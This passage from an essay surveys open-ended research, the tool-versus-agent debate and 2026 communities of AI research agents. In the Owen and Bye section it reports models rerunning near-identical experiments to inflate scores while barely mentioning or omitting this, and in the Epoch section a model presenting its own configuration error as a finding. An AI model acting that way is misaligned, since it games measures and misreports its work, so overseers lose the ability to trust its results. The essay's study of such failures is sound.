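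They call the first kind of structure "unified" and "factored", because the network represents each regularity once and keeps independent features separate, and the second "fractured" and "entangled". They attribute the difference to the order in which features developed. The skull's ancestors became symmetric between generations 20 and 36, long before there was a skull, and everything later built on that symmetry. The trained network had to learn everything at once, so it learned the skull's two sides separately.

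Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether the difference has practical effects. They retrained both kinds of network on one part of a picture, such as the area around the skull's mouth, first towards a changed version and then back to the original. After 30 rounds, the Picbreeder networks had done much less damage to the rest of the picture, even though Lehman and Stanley had searched for the best settings for the trained networks. This held for four changes that suited the networks' structure, such as opening the mouth. Both kinds of network did badly when the change was an arbitrary X painted on one side of the skull.

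If this carries over to research, a tool with a fixed target might produce a correct result that is hard for anyone else to build on. But the comparison covers only a few small pictures. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same weakness. Their example is that GPT-3 could add pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 could do both, and they accept that more data may have unified its arithmetic. They also don't know how much of Picbreeder's advantage comes from starting with small networks and how much from its users' choices.

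### Replacing the users with a model

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes new runs of Picbreeder in which Gemini 2.5, a Google AI model that can interpret images, replaced the users. The model looked at each set of pictures and chose which to breed. Each run had 2,000 sessions.

Their project page, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, reports how widely the published pictures spread across a space in which similar pictures are close together. The human archive scored 0.681. With the default settings, the model scored 0.614, hardly better than the 0.612 for random choices. In runs with 1,000 agents, it scored 0.665. On a similar measure based on written descriptions of the pictures, those runs scored 0.734, slightly above the human archive's 0.730.

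These scores make the model look better than it is. Random choices score fairly close to the human archive on both measures, so neither measure is much help in judging whether the pictures are worth having. In the runs with 1,000 agents, many pictures were dense, fine-grained patterns that people can't easily interpret. When the model could remember more of its earlier work, it kept returning to the tops of soft-drink cans. In one such run, every top-rated picture was a can lid, and the model had given each one full marks.

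The model did breed a car and a skull. Changing single connections in the skull's network had smoother effects than in the trained network, but did not control recognisable features such as the mouth. A model can do some of the selecting, but this one was a poor substitute for people, who have varied tastes and get bored.

### From pictures to experiments

A user can judge 15 pictures at a glance, and a new set costs almost nothing. Most research is slower and more expensive. If each of Picbreeder's 2.1 million pictures had been a one-hour experiment, running them one after another would have taken about 240 years. Laboratories can run experiments in parallel, but people still have to interpret the results, and they can judge only so much.

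A picture also can't be false, so a user who likes one that nobody else likes does no harm, and anyone who branches from it can see exactly what they are getting. A scientist who builds on another's result may be building on a mistake, and an interesting mistake will attract more people than a dull one. A research community that copied Picbreeder would therefore need to check results as well as choose among them. Mathematics comes closest to doing both, because a computer can easily check a formal proof, although people still have to decide which theorems are interesting.

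Picbreeder's users also did more than select pictures. Stanley had to notice that a pair of eyes could become wheels, and prefer a car to the alien he had planned. That takes less foresight than planning a route from an alien to a car, but it takes knowledge of cars and a willingness to change one's goal. The program could remain a bounded tool because its users were exploring. If they had only checked each picture against a specification for alien faces, they would have rejected the car.

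## The dispute over tools, services and agents, from 2016

Picbreeder's program offered pictures and left every choice to its users. Some people who worry about the dangers of AI have hoped that far more capable systems could work the same way. From 2011 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, defended this idea with the example of Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide whether to take it. Karnofsky called such a system a tool, as opposed to an agent, which would work out the best action and then carry it out. He thought programmers could nearly always keep these two steps separate, so people could have extremely useful AI that only gave them information.

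### Choosing what to learn from

The best-known reply was the essayist Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, from 2016. Gwern expected agents to displace tools partly because they are faster. If people account for a fraction h of the time a process takes, even infinitely fast software can speed it up by at most a factor of 1/h. Suppose an AI system takes nine days to design a compound and a chemist takes one day to approve it. Better software can make the process at most ten times as fast, and a competitor who does without the chemist can go faster still.

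People may also stop contributing much. In "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of programs, at first the players chose most of the moves. From about 2007 they increasingly lost games through their own mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent, because a system learns better if it can choose what to learn from. For example, a program might have to find the lowest of 1,024 temperature settings at which a dye breaks down. If it can choose each test after seeing the last result, it can test the middle of the remaining range each time and needs only 10 tests. If somebody fixes all the tests in advance, it needs 1,023 to be sure of the exact answer. Gwern's own examples include clinical trials that stop early once the result is clear, and neural networks that concentrate on the most relevant parts of an image.

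The best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer questions. Gwern notes that this proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

These arguments make a convincing case against passive tools but a less convincing one for goal-directed explorers. The program that tests the dye chooses every measurement, but it is still a bounded tool because it didn't choose the question and it stops when it has the answer.

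The distinction between choosing how to work and choosing what to work on gets harder to maintain as the task gets vaguer. A program told to find the temperature at which a dye breaks down has only its measurements to choose. If it is told to find out why dyes fade, it has to decide which dyes matter, what counts as an explanation and when to give up, so choosing how to do the work mostly means choosing what to work on.

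### Research as a collection of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler approached the question by asking what research consists of. He described general intelligence as something that a collection of AI services could have together, even if none of them had it alone. The services might include translating texts, designing machines and, crucially, developing new services. They might produce some agents, but Drexler did not think progress required them.

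AI research is made up of tasks that AI can do. One tool might generate training data, another search for good settings, and a third test the resulting model. Engineers can then use the new model to generate better data. AI improves AI in this loop, but no system has to modify itself or have improvement as a goal. Drexler argued that optimising a system for a bounded task is also a bounded task.

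By 2025 Drexler thought this process had begun. His essay *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* gives the example of automatic differentiation, software that works out how to adjust each connection in a neural network during training. Researchers used to derive the formulas by hand for every new kind of model. Once software did this, many more people could experiment with neural networks. Drexler expected a modest gain from removing one such bottleneck and a revolution from removing all of them.

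Gwern's point about speed follows from the same reasoning, because human judgement may be the last bottleneck. Drexler answered in 2019 that people can guide and monitor basic AI research from outside the loop. That would keep the process fast, but people would no longer select each result, so something inside the loop would have to do it.

Drexler also treats coordinating tools as just another task, which a language model could do. This coordinator is the closest his proposal comes to including an explorer. It is a bounded tool if it is told to run a fixed series of tests, but it has to decide what to work on next if it is told to "improve the model".

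In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals of its own and would be designed to explain the world without acting in it. Their paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describes a system with two parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions, with explicit estimates of uncertainty. People could use the system for research and to check what AI agents propose to do.

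A Scientist AI could provide much of the benefit that Gwern attributes to agents. A researcher could ask it which experiment would best distinguish between two theories, run the experiment and add the result to the data. The system wouldn't have to care about the answer. However, a very simple program could submit the question "What should we test next?" after every result and send the reply to an automated laboratory. The combination would choose its own experiments, even though the Scientist AI still had no goals.

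### Dividing up a vague goal

Under all these proposals, somebody has to turn large, vague aims into tasks. *How Lumpy AI Services?*, by the economist Robin Hanson, quotes several early readers of Drexler's report who doubted that this would work well. One of them, Peter McCluskey, considered the goal of curing cancer. Under Drexler's plan, people would divide it into narrower goals with a lot of help from AI, and check that each was compatible with human welfare. McCluskey thought the checking might delay a cure by hours or by months. He couldn't think of a realistic case where the delay would give people a strong reason to use an agent instead, but he found this one "close enough to be unsettling".

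A bigger problem than delay may be that people can only divide a goal into parts they know about. In 1992 Tasuku Honjo's laboratory discovered the protein PD-1 while looking for genes involved in the death of immune cells. Drugs that block PD-1 are now standard treatments for several cancers. Anyone dividing "cure cancer" into tasks in 1992 would have had little reason to include that search. The search was narrow enough for a bounded tool, but it depended on somebody wanting to know about immune cells for reasons unrelated to curing cancer. A population of tools could make discoveries like this if many people with different interests set the tasks, but probably not if one committee derived every task from a single goal.

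Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that neural networks trained on a whole task have tended to beat systems assembled from parts. He expected services to arrive first and a single agent to outperform them later. Language models partly confirm this, since one model can now write code, use tools and review results. But a general system doesn't have to be an explorer, because people can give it one fixed task at a time even if it can do almost anything.

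Hanson was more sympathetic to Drexler. He compared the critics to Marx, who expected each industry to end up with one dominant firm. Most scholars now think firms stay smaller unless they have a particular reason to grow, and Hanson thought AI systems of very wide scope would similarly have many separate parts. But like Coase, he noted that firms tend to do work themselves when it is hard to write a useful contract for it. Open-ended research is an extreme case, since nobody can specify an unknown discovery in advance. So if AI services resemble firms, research is one area where we should expect a single system to take on many tasks.

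Alexander (2019), in *Book Review*, found Drexler's main idea persuasive but was unsure whether thinking can be separated from agency. People constantly decide what to read, whom to ask and which part of a problem to tackle first, and systems that do the same might eventually outperform those that don't. If so, Alexander expected pressure to build them. He also thought that automating every part of AI research would be an odd project that nobody would choose first. That prediction now looks wrong, because Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that leading AI companies say they are building automated AI researchers.

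### Evolution is slow, and scientists choose their problems

Another critic quoted by Hanson pointed out that our only example of general intelligence is a species whose members pursue open-ended goals. One reply is that evolution had to put every ability into the same body. Alexander notes that engineers build cars, cranes and guns as separate machines, although one human body can run, lift and fight.

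Evolution works without explorers, but it goes through an enormous number of variants, and nearly all lineages have died out. Suppose one random variant in a billion is useful. A laboratory that tests 10,000 variants a day would find a useful one about every 274 years. If knowledge of the subject raised the success rate to one in 10,000, the laboratory would find one about every day.

Science is much faster than evolution, and this may be partly because scientists choose their own problems. But they also write down their results, learn from other people's failures and design their experiments deliberately. A bounded tool can have many of these other advantages. A language model that has learned from the scientific literature, for example, doesn't vary its ideas at random, even when somebody else has set the problem. So the comparison with evolution doesn't show how much of science's speed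 depends on having explorers.

### Set problems and open ones in 2026

Recent AI results allow a more direct comparison, because people specify some problems precisely and leave others open. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects every point in a network with the lowest total weight. For decades, computer scientists wanted a way to find it in linear time, meaning that the number of steps grows only in proportion to the size of the network. They already had a linear method that relied on random choices, and one without random choices that was very slightly slower.

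In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved the problem in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. By their account, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra produced all the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and the three researchers then verified, simplified and clarified the work.

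This settles one part of the dispute by showing that an AI system can have an important new idea about a question it didn't choose. But the question was unusually well prepared, because computer scientists had agreed for decades that it was worth answering, and a proof would show whether an answer was correct.

A set of tests can sometimes take the place of a proof. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI systems acting as researchers ten known faults of language models to reduce, such as deception. Each system searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour and tried to improve its scores on public tests of safety without damaging its general abilities. The systems' best methods beat those of 28 experienced people, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the systems the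 people's ideas to start from didn't help. Once people have chosen the fault and the tests, they may have little to add to the search.

A fixed measure of success isn't always enough, though. In Owen and Bye's test, models had to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of processor time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the published method's gain once Owen and Bye allowed for its slower training, and it seems to have relied on earlier methods. Fable 5 achieved none of the gain. Both models reran nearly identical experiments so that chance would produce a better score, and their reports barely mentioned this or left it out. Newer models that had probably learned about the published method still didn't match it, so they had trouble both thinking of ideas and carrying them out. A selector that relied on the reported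 scores would have kept methods that didn't work.

Owen and Bye work with Epoch AI, a research group that has also tested models on its own staff's work. In October 2026 the best models met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that these models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on those requiring judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' answers too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

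In November Epoch tested six models, including two newer ones. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the employee standard on any task, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

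These weaknesses are in the abilities an explorer needs most. For now, they are a reason to let people choose the questions, even if the models do most of the work. But the tasks come from a single organisation and models are improving quickly, so the results are weak evidence of what AI explorers could do in a few years.

Systems that choose their own next steps can also get stuck. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Papailiopoulos (2026) found that separate runs of the same research agent often levelled off at very different scores, because each run kept exploring ideas close to its early ones. The remedy was to periodically split a run into several copies. Each copy kept the files but started a new conversation, and after a fixed period the best-scoring copy continued. Across 13 tasks, this improved average scores by 66% over a single run and by 44% over the best of several separate runs, for the same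 amount of computing. Even an agent with considerable freedom can therefore benefit from outside selection, at least when there is a score to select by.

### The selector's bottleneck

If people select the results, they may have far too many to review. Suppose a population of bounded tools produces 10,000 candidate results a day, and 20 reviewers can each judge 25 a day. Together they can judge 500, or 5%. Judging all of them would take 400 reviewers.

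An AI filter could choose which 500 results the reviewers see. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 results are worth building on, and 90 of these look promising by current standards while 10 don't. The filter passes 60% of the 90, 1% of the 10, and enough worthless results to fill the remaining places. The table compares this with other ways of using the reviewers' time. In the third row, the filter passes four-fifths as many results of each kind. In the last row, an automatic check finds errors in 8,000 of the worthless results and removes them.

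| How the reviewers choose 500 results | Valuable results seen that look promising (out of 90) | Valuable results seen that look unpromising (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| With the AI filter | 54 | 0.1 |
| 400 with the filter and 100 at random from the rest | 43.7 | 0.18 |
| At random from the 2,000 that pass the error check | 22.5 | 2.5 |

With the filter, reviewers see twelve times as many valuable results of the familiar kind, but they see a valuable result that looks unpromising only every ten days instead of every two. This is a version of the danger that Cao and Yang see in judging new concepts by current standards. The models' preference for their own output could make it worse, because a filter might favour results that resemble its own work. Choosing a fifth of the results at random nearly doubles the number of unpromising-looking discoveries that reviewers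 see, but they see about ten fewer valuable results of the familiar kind each day.

The error check finds more of the unusual results because it doesn't involve judging what is important. It requires an easy and reliable way to detect errors, which mathematicians and programmers often have. AI agents can do some of this checking, and *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that they do it reliably when they can run the code. Medicine and history may have no comparable check. In every row, the reviewers still have to recognise a valuable result.

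Even a correct result may be of little immediate use to people. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once. A computer had checked some of the proofs, including one of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. But Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the next day that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. An open-ended system has to produce things that its observers can learn from, and a proof that nobody has understood doesn't yet meet that condition for people.

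Moshkovitz made more progress by asking an AI model to collect claims from different parts of the paper. This kind of help makes reviewers faster while leaving them to decide what deserves attention. If it let each of the 20 reviewers judge 100 results a day instead of 25, they could look at all 2,000 that pass the error check, at least until the tools started producing more.

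## Research communities made of language models, 2025 and 2026

Scientists produce more results than anyone could read, and they cope by reviewing one another's work. AI systems might do the same. Since 2025, several research groups have built small communities of language models that propose ideas, run experiments and build on earlier members' work. People set up these communities, but in most of them nobody assigns the next experiment.

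### How Station works

Chung and Du (2025), in *The Station*, describe an environment in which a few AI agents work on one research problem without a coordinator. People write a description of the problem and a program that scores solutions, and can then leave Station to run by itself. Time passes in "ticks". In each tick, every agent receives one message and sends one reply, which may contain several actions. An agent's life goes as follows:

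1. A new agent reads a short introduction, passes a simple test on it and chooses a name. It can start a new lineage or join an existing one that runs on the same model. If it joins one, it can read its predecessors' private notes.
2. For its first 50 ticks, it can't see what agents outside its lineage have submitted.
3. After that, it can read everything. It can submit code for scoring, write to another agent, post on a public forum or stop to reflect.
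4. If it writes a paper, a separate AI reviewer checks whether the experiments are extensive enough, whether the conclusions go too far and whether the paper repeats earlier work. Accepted papers go into a permanent archive.
5. The agent leaves when it wants to or when it reaches an age limit, such as 300 ticks. A new agent on the same model takes its place.

Chung and Du isolate newcomers so that they don't all converge on the leading method. Limited communication helps in Zollman's model for the same reason. Station's one central intervention is an automatic message to all the agents, sent when the best score hasn't improved for a set time, such as 100 ticks, with instructions to reread the archive, abandon the leading method and start again from something simpler. No agent directs the others, but the people who wrote this rule influence when the community changes course.

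### Tasks with a score

Chung and Du tested Station on five tasks with five agents. Two ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, two on the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash and one on OpenAI's GPT-5.

| Task | Station | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting 32 circles into a square (sum of radii) | 2.93957 | 2.93794 |
| The same with 26 circles | 2.63598 | 2.63586 |
| Combining measurements of single cells from different experiments | 0.5877 | 0.5867 |
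| Predicting activity in a zebrafish's brain (average error, so lower is better) | 0.02637 | 0.02662 |
| Predicting properties of RNA | 66.3% | 63.4% |
| Training a network to solve box-pushing puzzles without a model of the game | 94.9% | 91.1% |

Most of the margins are small. On the single-cell task, Station's method did better than the previous best on two mouse datasets but worse on four human datasets. However, the agents found it in fewer than 5,000 trials, while the earlier system, which also used language models, needed roughly 130,000 to 260,000.

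The single-cell method also shows how the agents benefited from inheriting earlier work. Cells of the same type can look different when laboratories measure them under different conditions. Programs correct for this by linking similar cells across experiments, but too many links hide real differences. An agent called Praxis II had concluded that the leading method was close to its limit. It then read a note by its predecessor, Praxis I, that treating all data points alike can do harm, which suggested making more links where there are many similar cells and fewer where there are few. Thirteen ticks later, Praxis II had the best score, and its code was still part of the final method more than 1,000 ticks after that. A list of top scores would not have preserved the note, because it described a problem rather than a better program.

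Chung and Du also ran Station for 700 ticks with no task, telling five agents on different models that they were free to do anything. The agents noticed that the same action used up different amounts of their limited text allowance. This happened because messages from other agents kept adding to the text each one had to process, but the agents decided that Station had a metabolism, and later that it was alive. They agreed that only one of them should be active at a time. This reduced the sudden jumps in usage because fewer messages circulated, but the agents took it as proof of their theory. Agents in two further runs also became preoccupied with consciousness.

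Chung and Du blame the models' readiness to agree with one another and the lack of outside evidence. But the agents did have evidence, since their rule worked. They lacked a test that could distinguish their theory from the ordinary explanation, such as letting several agents act at once without sending public messages. The agents were free to run such a test, but apparently none saw the need.

### Three papers with the findings removed

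Most research falls between a task with an exact score and no task at all. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, adapted Station to questions that have no score, such as how a neural network solves a puzzle. Agents then have to judge for themselves which results matter, and they may pick easy questions and persuade themselves that these are important. Du and Chung call this the "streetlight effect", after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. They added two mechanisms to counter it:

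- The Supervisor is an agent that holds the others to their plans. Each of the others proposes a research direction and commits to it for at least 60 ticks, and the Supervisor refuses nearly all requests to switch sooner. It can't run experiments, publish papers or suggest directions.
- In Meta Reflection, agents stop work every 50 ticks and assess their own research as an outside human expert would. The prompts ask, for example, whether they have overstated their results or followed the other agents too closely. GPT-5.5 writes all the assessments, whichever model an agent normally runs on.

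Each run had six agents, three on Gemini 3.1 Pro, two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and one on GPT-5.5. It lasted 300 ticks, without internet access. Du and Chung took the questions from three papers that their authors had presented as talks at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. They gave the agents each paper's main question and experimental materials but not its findings:

- The planning task asks whether a network that has learned to solve box-pushing puzzles plans its moves ahead.
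- The patterns task asks whether a small number of underlying patterns can describe a language model's responses to many different texts.
- The memory task asks how a network represents time when it has to recall something after a delay.

Before the runs, Du and Chung divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 claims. After the runs, another AI system wrote up the agents' work as a long report, and GPT-5.5 counted the claims that the report both stated and supported with evidence. An author of the planning paper graded six reports without knowing which system had produced them, and agreed with GPT-5.5 on 64 of 66 judgements.

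Du and Chung compared Station with two centrally organised systems. In OpenAI's Codex Multiagent-v2, one agent delegates tasks to others. In AI Scientist-v2, a search program decides which experiments to extend. The table shows the percentage of claims each system recovered and, in brackets, the number of tokens (short pieces of text) its models wrote, in millions.

| System | Planning | Patterns | Memory | Average recovered |
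|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station, 300 ticks | 75.8% (7.5–9.0) | 70.4% (5.8–11.0) | 41.9% (6.5–7.7) | 62.7% |
| Station, first 100 ticks | 72.4% (3.2–3.5) | 70.4% (2.5–4.0) | 40.7% (2.8–2.9) | 61.2% |
| Codex Multiagent-v2 | 6.1% (3.3–4.3) | 33.3% (3.2–4.3) | 6.7% (1.8–2.3) | 15.4% |
| AI Scientist-v2, on three different models | 6.1–19.2% (5.3–10.8) | 32.4–37.0% (7.8–48.6) | 0.0–11.1% (31.5–60.7) | 14.4–20.6% |

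Station's lead doesn't come from writing more. On the first two tasks, Station had written about as much as Codex after 100 ticks but had recovered far more of the claims. On the memory task, AI Scientist-v2 wrote at least four times as much as Station and recovered at most 11.1% of the claims. Du and Chung also gave the other systems at least as much time for experiments as Station used on average.

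The agents might have remembered some of the findings, because the planning paper appeared in April 2025 and some of the models were trained on later data. But the centrally organised systems used models from the same families and recovered little, and the models also recovered little when Du and Chung asked them directly. Chung also co-wrote the planning paper, on which Station did best, so it would be useful for somebody else to repeat the test with other papers.

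### Why Station did better

When Du and Chung removed both the Supervisor and Meta Reflection, recovery on the planning task fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. The agents still found signs of planning inside the network, but they less often altered those signs to see whether the network changed its route. They also spent an average of 55.5 ticks on each project, down from 67.0. In the full version, agents followed 71.7% of the reflections with experiments that deepened or checked the existing work. That figure means little by itself, since agents might do the same after an ordinary tick.

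Du and Chung removed both mechanisms at once, and on only one task, so we can't tell which of them helped. But without them Station still reached 57.9%, three times the best result of the centrally organised systems on that task, so most of its lead must have another cause.

Du and Chung do not attribute the Station's results to its lack of a central controller, because the systems also differ in their models and working methods. The lack of a controller may have helped. In the planning task, the centrally organised systems chose unsuitable things to look for early on, which weakened their later experiments, and a community with several independent starting points is less exposed to one bad choice. But each Station run also mixed three families of model, while each run of the other systems relied on one, and He and colleagues' network experiment used 16 copies of a single model. A fair test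 would give a central controller the same mixture of models, archive and prompts as the Station.

The last 200 ticks are also a problem for the idea that Station is open-ended, because they raised the average recovery by only 1.5 percentage points, well within the variation between runs. The agents may have made other discoveries in that time, since the test only counts findings in the papers. But the test provides no evidence that a longer run would keep producing important results.

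### What the agents missed

The agents usually found the first part of an explanation but failed to build on it. In the planning task, they didn't discover that the network works forwards from the boxes and backwards from their destinations. In the patterns task, they recovered every claim about whether the patterns exist, but only 18.5% of the claims about using them, for instance to predict the response to one text from the responses to others. In the memory task, they often tried to improve the network's memory instead of explaining it, probably because improvement can be scored. They recovered only 7.4% of the claims about why some networks forget abruptly.

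One of the planning paper's authors also rated 24 of the agents' research proposals that did not overlap with the paper's findings. The author gave 75% of them 1 or 2 points out of 5, mostly because they focused on details that would reveal little about the main question. One expert can be wrong, and people may undervalue a question that later proves important. But together with the missing explanations, the ratings suggest that the agents are better at answering questions than at choosing them.

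The agents did better on a question about "subliminal learning". If a language model that favours cats writes lists of numbers, a second model trained on those numbers may come to favour cats too. The agents found that this worked best when the trainable part of the second model was neither very small nor very large. Human researchers reported the same result around the same time, which makes it a multiple discovery like those on Ogburn and Thomas's list. The agents then found that training only the network's early layers restored the effect when a large trainable part had prevented it. Du and Chung repeated this with five animals. In one setting, the preference for cats rose from about 4% to 30%.

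As far as Du and Chung know, the second finding is new. But they chose the topic, suggested some general lines of investigation and made the final selection themselves by searching the agents' reports for results worth checking.

### Teams that organise themselves

*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a community of three "analysts", which propose experiments, and six agents that run them. All nine use Claude Sonnet 4.6. They start without teams, read the task and the best program so far, criticise one another's proposals and then form teams around the most promising directions. Every agent can see all the results, including a list of dead ends. If a team's experiments stop producing improvements, the agents reopen the discussion and can merge, split or replace teams.

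On 24 biomedical tasks, AutoScientists ranked higher than 74.4% of human entries on average, compared with 66.1% for a single agent on the same model. The scores varied a lot between tasks, so this is only modest evidence. The difference was clearer when the systems tried to improve the training of a small language model. AutoScientists needed 34 experiments to reach a level that took the single agent 65. When AutoScientists started from a program it had already improved, it found seven more improvements in 93 experiments, though one only recalibrated the starting score. The single agent found none in 100 and never proposed the first change that AutoScientists made.

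Gao and colleagues then removed parts of the system on four tasks, and every removal made the results worse. When agents couldn't see one another's work at all, their score for predicting which cells communicate fell from 0.924 to 0.435. On two tasks about the properties of drugs, however, agents that worked alone did better than agents that shared results but couldn't comment on them (0.853 against 0.819, and 0.784 against 0.714). If this isn't chance, sharing results without criticism can be worse than not sharing them, perhaps because the agents all follow the same misleading success.

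### An open competition

*Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild for New Discoveries* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a website that opened in March 2026 and lets anybody's AI agent join. The organisers choose unsolved mathematical problems and publish a program that checks and scores answers to each. Agents can download the best answers, discuss them on a forum and submit improvements. By May 2026, agents had set records on 11 of 15 problems.

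The best-known record concerns the kissing number, which is the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions it is 12. In 11 dimensions nobody knows it, but an earlier AI system had found an arrangement of 593 balls. EinsteinArena asked for 594 and scored each answer by how much the balls overlapped, so a valid answer had to score zero. The agents got there in several steps:

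1. One agent found an arrangement with an overlap of 0.156. Others made small improvements to it but couldn't get close to zero.
2. Another agent submitted a quite different arrangement, with an overlap of 0.0119, and several agents refined it.
3. An agent called KawaiiCorgi noticed that the score was awkward to minimise directly. It used a smoother formula instead, which reduced the remaining overlap to about 10⁻⁵⁰.
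4. It then noticed that the numbers describing the angles between the balls were almost exactly whole numbers. Rounding them produced an exact solution.

No agent had planned this sequence, and the competitors helped one another by publishing their answers. According to Together AI, the company behind the site, its human staff also contributed by improving the checking program overnight, because ordinary computer arithmetic wasn't precise enough. The organisers then had agents extend the result, which reached 604 balls by 11 April.

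The 11 records vary in importance. One, for fitting circles into a rectangle, improved the previous best only in the seventh decimal place. Bianchi and colleagues worry that a public ranking may encourage agents to chase quick gains. The forum partly compensates by preserving partial ideas and failed attempts that a ranking would discard.

### Who chooses the questions

Another system from 2026, CORAL, also gives its agents a shared memory. But as Bianchi and colleagues point out, its agents all use the same model and work within a single organised run, so strangers can't join later and continue the work.

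*Agentic Thought Collectives* proposes communities of AI agents that would formulate their own problems and widen their search without human help. OmniScientist, a framework proposed in 2025, would instead keep people in the community. Human researchers could join the agents' projects, which would draw on a map of the existing literature. Users would see two results at a time and vote for one without knowing which system had produced each.

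| Community | Who sets the problem | What selects results | What later work inherits | Do members choose their own direction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station, 2025 | People | A score and an AI reviewer | Papers, code, forum posts and private notes | Yes, within the problem |
| Station, 2026 | People | An AI reviewer and an AI writer of the final report | The same | Yes, but they have to keep to it for a time |
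| AutoScientists | People | Criticism by other agents, then a score | The best program, all results and a list of dead ends | Yes, within the task and mostly as teams |
| EinsteinArena | People | A checking program and a ranking | The best answers and the forum | Yes, among the listed problems |
| *Agentic Thought Collectives* (proposed) | The agents | Peer review that favours novelty and robustness | Knowledge from earlier generations | Yes |

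In every community that has produced results, people chose the main problem. Station's members are still goal-directed explorers, because they choose their own smaller questions within that problem and pursue them over many ticks. The agents in AutoScientists and EinsteinArena have less freedom to choose questions, since a fixed score defines success, but they aren't bounded tools either, because they choose their methods and can switch from one line of work to another.

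The 2026 version of Station also relies on human judgement in less obvious ways. People wrote prompts instructing the agents to assess their work as a human expert would, and human papers were the test of success. An agent that found something important outside those papers would have received no credit for it in the main comparison. The Supervisor makes the agents more persistent but doesn't give the community a goal of its own, so Station is still not a group agent.

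In these experiments, the agents in Codex Multiagent-v2 that receive their tasks from another agent are the closest to bounded tools. Their poor results are some evidence that such tools do badly when an AI system plans the research, but much weaker evidence about tools that work for people, because a human expert might have chosen better things to look for. Testing this would require giving the same models and experiment time to two communities, one in which the agents choose each next question and one in which human researchers do.

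## The loss of variety when members share a model

Copies of a language model have learned from the same text in the same way, so they tend to try the same things first and make the same mistakes. The thousandth copy therefore usually adds much less to a community than the second. When He and colleagues gave 16 copies of a model a map to search, nearly all of them started in the middle.

### How many searchers a thousand copies are worth

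Survey statisticians have a formula for a similar problem. Neighbours often give similar answers, so 1,000 people from one town reveal less about a country than 1,000 people from all over it. Suppose n members each estimate some quantity, their errors have variance σ², and the average correlation between two members' errors is r. The variance of their average estimate is then

σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

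For m independent members it would be σ²/m. The group is therefore worth

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent members, which is its effective number. With n = 1,000 and r = 0.1, the denominator is 1 + 99.9 = 100.9, so the effective number is 9.9, or about 10. Another thousand copies would raise it by less than 0.1. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) includes a proof that the effective number can never exceed 1/r.

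| Members | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 91.0 | 9.9 | 2.5 |

The formula applies to members who pool their answers by averaging or voting. In a search, one success may be enough, and it then matters why the members are correlated. Suppose each copy has, on average, a 1% chance of solving an open problem. Ten independent searchers would have a 9.6% chance between them, and a thousand would almost certainly succeed. A thousand copies with a correlation of 0.1 could do about as well as either group:

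- The model may have blind spots. If each copy has a 10.9% chance on 9.2% of problems and no chance on the rest, a thousand copies will solve only about 9.2% of problems.
- The copies may occasionally all do the same thing, which is how *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) models correlation. If this happens 10% of the time and they work independently otherwise, they will solve about 90% of problems.

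So "about 10" is a fair estimate for a search if the copies share blind spots, but far too low if they only sometimes behave alike. Shared blind spots are probably more common. According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), one model's answers are correlated because some questions are harder for it than others.

Measured correlations are often well above 0.1. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one most of 100 people had given. Across 1,000 questions, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which gives an effective number of 2.2. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The majority vote was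 right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Kohli gives an effective number of 5.8 for people. But since people defined the right answers, any view that the models shared and most people rejected counted as a shared error.

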